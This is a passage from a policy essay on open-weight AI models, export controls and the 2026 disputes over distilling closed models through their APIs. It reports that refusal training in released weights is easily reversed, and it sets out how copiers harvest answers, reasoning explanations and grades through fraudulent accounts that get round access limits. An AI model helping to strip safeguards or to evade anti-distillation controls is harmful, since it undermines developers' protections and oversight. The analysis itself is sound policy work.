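The remaining control is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. The effects of that training are stored in the weights, which anyone who has them can change. AISI says users can often reverse such training easily. They may not need to, since The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful tasks in its tests.

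### What it takes to run one

At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Users can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which somewhat reduces its quality. At four bits, GLM-5.3 takes up about 380 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum, or little more than two bits per parameter. Kimi K3 at four bits needs about 1.4 terabytes, or three such servers.

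That is too much for most individuals, but a university, a medium-sized company or a criminal group with money could manage it easily. Everyone else can rent access to the model. On the day Willison wrote about Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

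Training a base model like GLM-5 would take about 2,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. A country that could never assemble such a cluster can still run the finished model on one server and then improve it with far fewer chips. For example, a cluster of 128 chips could repeat DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 in seven weeks.

Many government-backed AI projects already build on open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of such projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. More than half would therefore be affected if open models were no longer available.

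### Where export controls can still act

An export rule cannot control copies of a model already in circulation, because no exporter is left to license. Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If so, the candidates are the stage just before release, the companies that host models, and the supply of training chips.

Before a model's weights are released, a government can still test it and refuse permission, because only the developer has copies. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the launch and a few days before the weights came out, but they had no power to delay the release. Only China could have done that. China's October draft could create a licensing power for this purpose, but officials have promised automatic licences for open releases.

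A country that blocks open-weight releases on its own gains little. In December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which matches Fable 5's general score on the index Raschka uses. If the US government had forbidden that release, the public would have lost no capability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher. If the Chinese government had instead blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody else had published a comparable model first, the public would have waited only 27 more days for weights at Fable 5's level, until Ergo's release. For a longer delay, both governments, and eventually others, would have to block releases.

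Developers can slow down voluntarily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a middle course between full openness and full secrecy that combines tiered release with investment in technical safeguards. Z.ai's pause was a small step of this kind. It gave defenders two weeks' warning, but Anthropic's tests suggest it did little to improve the safeguards.

Because the best open models need expensive servers, most people will use them through hosting companies. Governments could require these companies to screen requests for help with cyberattacks, much as closed developers do. Moonshot's licence already gives it some leverage, since it could demand screening in its agreements with large hosts. Screening by hosts would stop casual misuse, but it would not affect criminal groups or foreign intelligence services that have their own servers, and those are the attackers that worry governments most.

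The US government could also order American websites to stop distributing the weights. Copies would remain available abroad, so the order would mainly inconvenience law-abiding users. It could also face the free speech objections raised against the encryption rules.

**Training chips.** Chip controls take effect before a developer has a model to publish. They are also the only one of these measures that the United States can apply to a Chinese developer without Beijing's help, but they are hard to enforce. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which need an export licence. If it did, stricter enforcement might have delayed Kimi K3. It would have been less effective against GLM-5.3, whose improvement came from post-training.

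Chip shortages may encourage open releases, because a developer that cannot buy enough hardware to sell its model worldwide loses less revenue by publishing the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Publishing the weights let other companies meet that demand on their own chips.

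### The case for open weights

AISI, which ran some of the tests with the most worrying results, also relies on open weights. Its Model Transparency team and other safety researchers need to look inside a model, which an API does not allow. Open weights also let users keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and count on it not changing. Open models are often cheaper too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

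Companies that build on other people's models have an interest in that competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter published in July 2026, compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hinder American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's lead. The comparison with software holds for cost and shared learning but is weaker for safety. Users of open-source software want its flaws fixed and can patch them, but the people most likely to misuse an open model don't want to restore its safeguards.

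Supporters of open models answer that the same tools protect people. Hugging Face, the site that distributes many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

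After a run of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asked whether he had underestimated the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He sees October as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also describes a large effort to patch the internet that seems to be working. The month is poor evidence against open models in particular, because audits using closed models from OpenAI and Google found the best-known flaws, which were in the programming language PHP (The Next Web, October 2026).

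National independence is probably the strongest argument for open-weight models outside the United States and China. In June, a US government order cut off every foreign customer from Fable 5 for 18 days. No government can do that to a model on a customer's own server. Customers can depend on an open-weight release because it can't be withdrawn, though this also makes it dangerous.

But that independence lasts only as long as the model stays useful, and eventually a newer one will be needed. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) on what China's draft controls mean for AI sovereignty, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. A ministry that licenses each release could block the next Kimi from being released abroad, and a government that had built its public services on the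 old one would slowly fall behind. Ergo makes this less likely to be a disaster, though by Raschka's figures the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* raises a similar worry for Europe, warning that adopting Chinese models uncritically would swap one dependency for another. An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in Ethiopia, which was cheap to accept and hard to replace because so much else was connected to it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a country can move a downloaded model to other servers far more easily than it can replace a phone network, as long as it hasn't bought the data centre, cloud software and support from the same supplier.

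### American policy since 2024

When the US government last studied open-weight models at length, in 2024, the best ones were American. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, worried that rivals would learn from them and that open weights could undercut chip controls. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, noted that leading laboratories had already built models on the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2. The report still recommended monitoring the risks for the time being instead of restricting open models, and the AI Diffusion Rule likewise excluded published weights from its controls.

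By 2026 the leading open-weight models were coming from China. American export controls were designed to keep technology in the country, so they do little about models that arrive from abroad, and BIS no longer has a control category for any model weights. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models has so far left out open models. CAISI tests the Chinese models and publishes the results, so defenders at least know what to expect.

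Some officials have reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and did not think such bans were useful. It called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on use might be justified for a defence contractor worried about hidden flaws in a foreign model. It would not help prevent cyberattacks, because attackers could still use the models while the American companies defending against them could not.

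## Copying a model through its interface: the 2026 distillation dispute

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. A few days earlier, the White House science adviser had accused the company of training the model on answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic keeps that model's weights private and had launched it only six weeks before. During 2026, American companies and agencies made similar accusations against five other Chinese developers. If the accusations are true, competitors can copy some of a closed model's capabilities without obtaining its weights or training methods.

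### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation uses a strong *teacher* model to improve a weaker *student*. A developer with only API access to the teacher would work like this:

1. It writes many prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies.
3. It discards bad replies, for example by running the code against tests.
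4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining replies.

In step 4, the student reads a prompt *x* and adjusts its weights to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y_t* | *x*, *y_1*, …, *y_(t−1)*),

where *y_t* is token number *t* of the teacher's reply and *q* is the probability the student gives to that token. The better the student predicts the teacher's words, the lower *L* becomes.

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned, including those for options the teacher did not choose. An API customer usually sees only the chosen words, so each reply carries less information.

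Filtering makes up for some of that loss. If the teacher solves 60% of a set of problems on any one try, and the copier collects four independent attempts at each, at least one will be right about 97% of the time. The copier can then train on answers much better than the teacher's typical work.

Distillation is also a routine and legitimate technique. Toner told the Senate in April that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that use answers from a rival's model to build a competing product, which the American developers' terms of service forbid.

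### Final answers, reasoning and grades

A student model learns almost nothing about how to solve the next mathematics problem from a final answer, which may be a single number. It learns more from the full reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens and shows how to divide up the problem, check a step and abandon a bad idea. This is one reason OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection because the model can often write a plausible explanation of an answer it has already given. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude for large numbers of these explanations. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

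A copier can also have a model grade answers. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against set criteria, which would let Claude act as the scorer in another model's reinforcement learning. That model would learn from its own attempts and would not have to imitate Claude's writing. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent this.

### How much ability transfers

DeepSeek's paper on R1 directly compared reinforcement learning with distillation almost two years ago. Guo and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other had none and learned instead from the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1's help.

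| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model had a twentieth of R1's parameters but scored within about seven points of it on AIME and nine points below it on the science test. The comparison favors distillation in one sense, because it leaves out what DeepSeek spent on training the teacher. But a company that copies a rival's model avoids that cost too, so this is the right comparison for export policy. Guo and colleagues still concluded that surpassing the best existing models might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

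Much smaller sets of examples can also work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models and trained a version of the same Qwen model on just 1,000 examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when made to reason for longer. A version trained on all 59,000 examples collected solved 16.

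A thousand examples cannot teach much new mathematics, so Qwen had probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the examples taught it to reason at length. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment using 17,000 examples. Training on reasoning that led to wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points compared with training on correct examples, while shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more. This suggests that the student learns mainly the structure of an argument.

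Weak student models gain less from distillation. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from training on long reasoning and often learned better from shorter, simpler examples. Copying ordinary answers also has limits. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on ChatGPT's replies. The models picked up its style well enough to impress human raters, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied replies did not cover.

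The strength of the base model therefore matters as much as the number of examples. But these experiments mostly tested mathematics, programming and short questions. They provide little evidence about whether a student model can learn to complete day-long software tasks, the kind of skill that Chinese companies allegedly wanted in 2026.

### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made accusations of distillation in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the most detail, alleging that three companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

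Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports those figures in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, along with the accusation that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made against Moonshot in July.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added StepFun and Z.ai to the list. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The details about Z.ai come from *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

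| Company accused | Alleged volume | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February | Tool use, programming, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges with Claude | Programming and tool use by agents |
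| Alibaba | 28.8 million interactions with Claude | Software engineering, customer service dialogue |
| StepFun | No separate figure | Programming and agents |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | No details |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal a fifth of the examples it used in R1's third training stage. That is far too few to account for a whole model, but 150 times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues needed to double a model's mathematics score. MiniMax allegedly had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

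The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the September advisory either, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength.

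### What outsiders could confirm

The accusers have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accused. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and it can cite distillation to counter the argument that cheap Chinese models prove those controls useless. The US government published its advisory weeks before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi at which AI was likely to come up.

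Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check its claims. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that Moonshot had copied Fable 5.

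The agencies' account of DeepSeek has an error in its dates. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and its revisions of both during 2025 may explain some of the other entries. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had given away. These mistakes do not disprove the accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about its details.

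The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models. Buying that data would have cost little. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted had produced 5,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have paid about $11,000. A hundred times as many exchanges would have cost about $1.1 million. If DeepSeek did save a large amount, the saving came from research it did not have to do.

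Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had only about 18 days to collect answers from Fable 5 before it put Kimi K3 online. That is long enough to gather examples for the last stages of post-training, but Fable 5 cannot have contributed much to the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Some support for the accusations came from the Chinese side in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The sources are anonymous, and a company that has missed a deadline may want to blame something outside its control. But their explanation would make little sense unless Z.ai had been relying on American models.

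Sources disagree about how much such copying has helped China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report in November, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' strategies. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason China can follow quickly, and considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese researchers. Her view fits the public evidence better. R1-Zero learned to reason without imitating worked solutions, and the controlled studies show that a student model needs a strong base model, which distillation does not supply.

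### What the countermeasures cost

Hiding a model's reasoning is the simplest defence against distillation, but it disadvantages every customer. A programmer who cannot read how a model reached a wrong answer finds it harder to correct the prompt. Outside safety researchers lose a way to look for deception, although the company's own staff can still read the reasoning.

Developers also monitor usage. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect repetitive prompts aimed at one skill and coordinated activity across accounts. But honest customers can behave the same way. Scientists testing a model and companies sorting insurance claims both send thousands of similar prompts. Simple volume limits would be worse. The average account in the alleged Alibaba campaign sent about 27 messages a day, so a daily limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary programmers.

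Identity checks burden small users most. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people had often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A student, or a researcher at a little-known university abroad, may find it harder to prove their identity than a large bank would.

The September advisory also recommends a more troubling measure, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. The risk comes from imperfect detection, because an innocent customer mistaken for a copier gets a slightly worse answer and has no way of knowing it. A researcher who sends thousands of test questions is especially likely to be mistaken for a copier, and could then publish a false measurement of the model's ability or safety. With a refusal, the user at least knows that something has gone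 wrong. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this general kind that would not degrade the service for legitimate customers, but it can achieve this only as far as it can tell customers and copiers apart.

Sharing information between companies burdens users much less, and it is needed because a defence by only two companies mostly moves the copying to their competitors. Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). American developers already share some warnings under a 2015 law on cybersecurity information, but Toner has heard that their lawyers advise them to limit this in case it breaks antitrust rules. She wants the Justice Department to state plainly that developers may cooperate on defence.

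None of these measures covers conversations that a third party has already collected. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described buying such data as a route that is hard to close. The House committees also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

Toner warns more broadly that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good. They could drive away customers by restricting how American companies offer their products, and take staff away from more serious work, such as detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She gives two recent examples of other losses. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April hackers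 took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. By comparison, all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would total about a third of a terabyte, assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange and about four bytes per token. The Mercor data may not all be useful for training, but a company that spends its security budget on API monitoring and neglects its suppliers has the wrong priorities.

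### Proposed laws and sanctions

American law does not clearly forbid distillation. The developers treat it as a breach of contract, but contracts are hard to enforce against a company in China. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data in this way might count as improper acquisition of a trade secret, but the argument is untested. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and noted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

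Two bills on distillation are still pending in Congress. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. In October, members of both parties backed a milder bill, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Like the Remote Access Security Act, both bills will lapse in January unless they become law first.

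The government could act sooner through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to restrict its models. In April, the White House had issued a memo accusing China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). The Lawfare article expressed doubt that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and seven months later Moonshot was reportedly still copying American models.

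A broad ban on distillation would be hard to write. The same query can come from a student, a safety researcher or a competitor, so the law would have to depend on what the person later does with the answer. It could also catch American start-ups that train small models on a larger model's output. And it would invite an awkward comparison with how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models, using other people's writing, mostly without permission, which they are defending in lawsuits. A narrower law against using fraudulent accounts to obtain training data would avoid most of these problems.

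### How much compute a copier still needs

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because a copier still needs a minimum amount of compute, but it does not say how much. The experiments suggest that copying takes very little. Muennighoff and colleagues used about 10^19 FLOP for their training run. If Alibaba used the 18 trillion tokens it reported, training the base model took roughly 350,000 times as much, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-times rule.

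Training on the output of larger campaigns still takes little compute compared with pre-training. At 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges make 80 billion tokens. A cluster of 128 H100s could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them in about four days. V3's pre-training used about 185 times as many tokens. The American developer's chips generate the answers, so a Chinese company that buys those answers is in effect using hardware it is not allowed to import.

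Most of the compute therefore goes into training the base model. A company that starts from downloaded weights can skip that training, so chip controls will barely slow its copying. But to match the frontier, a company has to train a larger base model of its own and then run reinforcement learning on it, both of which take many chips.

The November reports support the same conclusion. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the sources said it was delayed, partly by safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, though the new American limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, an improvement built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months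 to a year or more if it lost overseas computing altogether. On these accounts, better safeguards contributed to a delay of a month or so at one company, while losing access to chips could delay the other's releases by at least six months.

An export control on weights that leaves API access open, such as the AI Diffusion Rule or China's draft, still protects most of what it was written to protect. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, while someone who copies its answers gets only a weaker form of the skills they asked about, and only if they already have a good base model. Filters add some protection for the most dangerous skills, because a copier can't train on exploits that the model refuses to write. But general programming ability carries over, and a student model that programs well can learn to write exploits from other sources.

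Copying shortens the leader's lead. Suppose a follower without access to the leader's answers would need twice as much compute to reach the same capability. By the delay formula, closing the API to copiers would then delay the follower by another two to eight months, depending on how fast methods improve. That is about as much as stricter chip enforcement would add in 2027 in Rhodium Group's scenario. Nobody has measured whether the factor is two, and shutting out all foreign customers would be a large sacrifice for a delay of that length.
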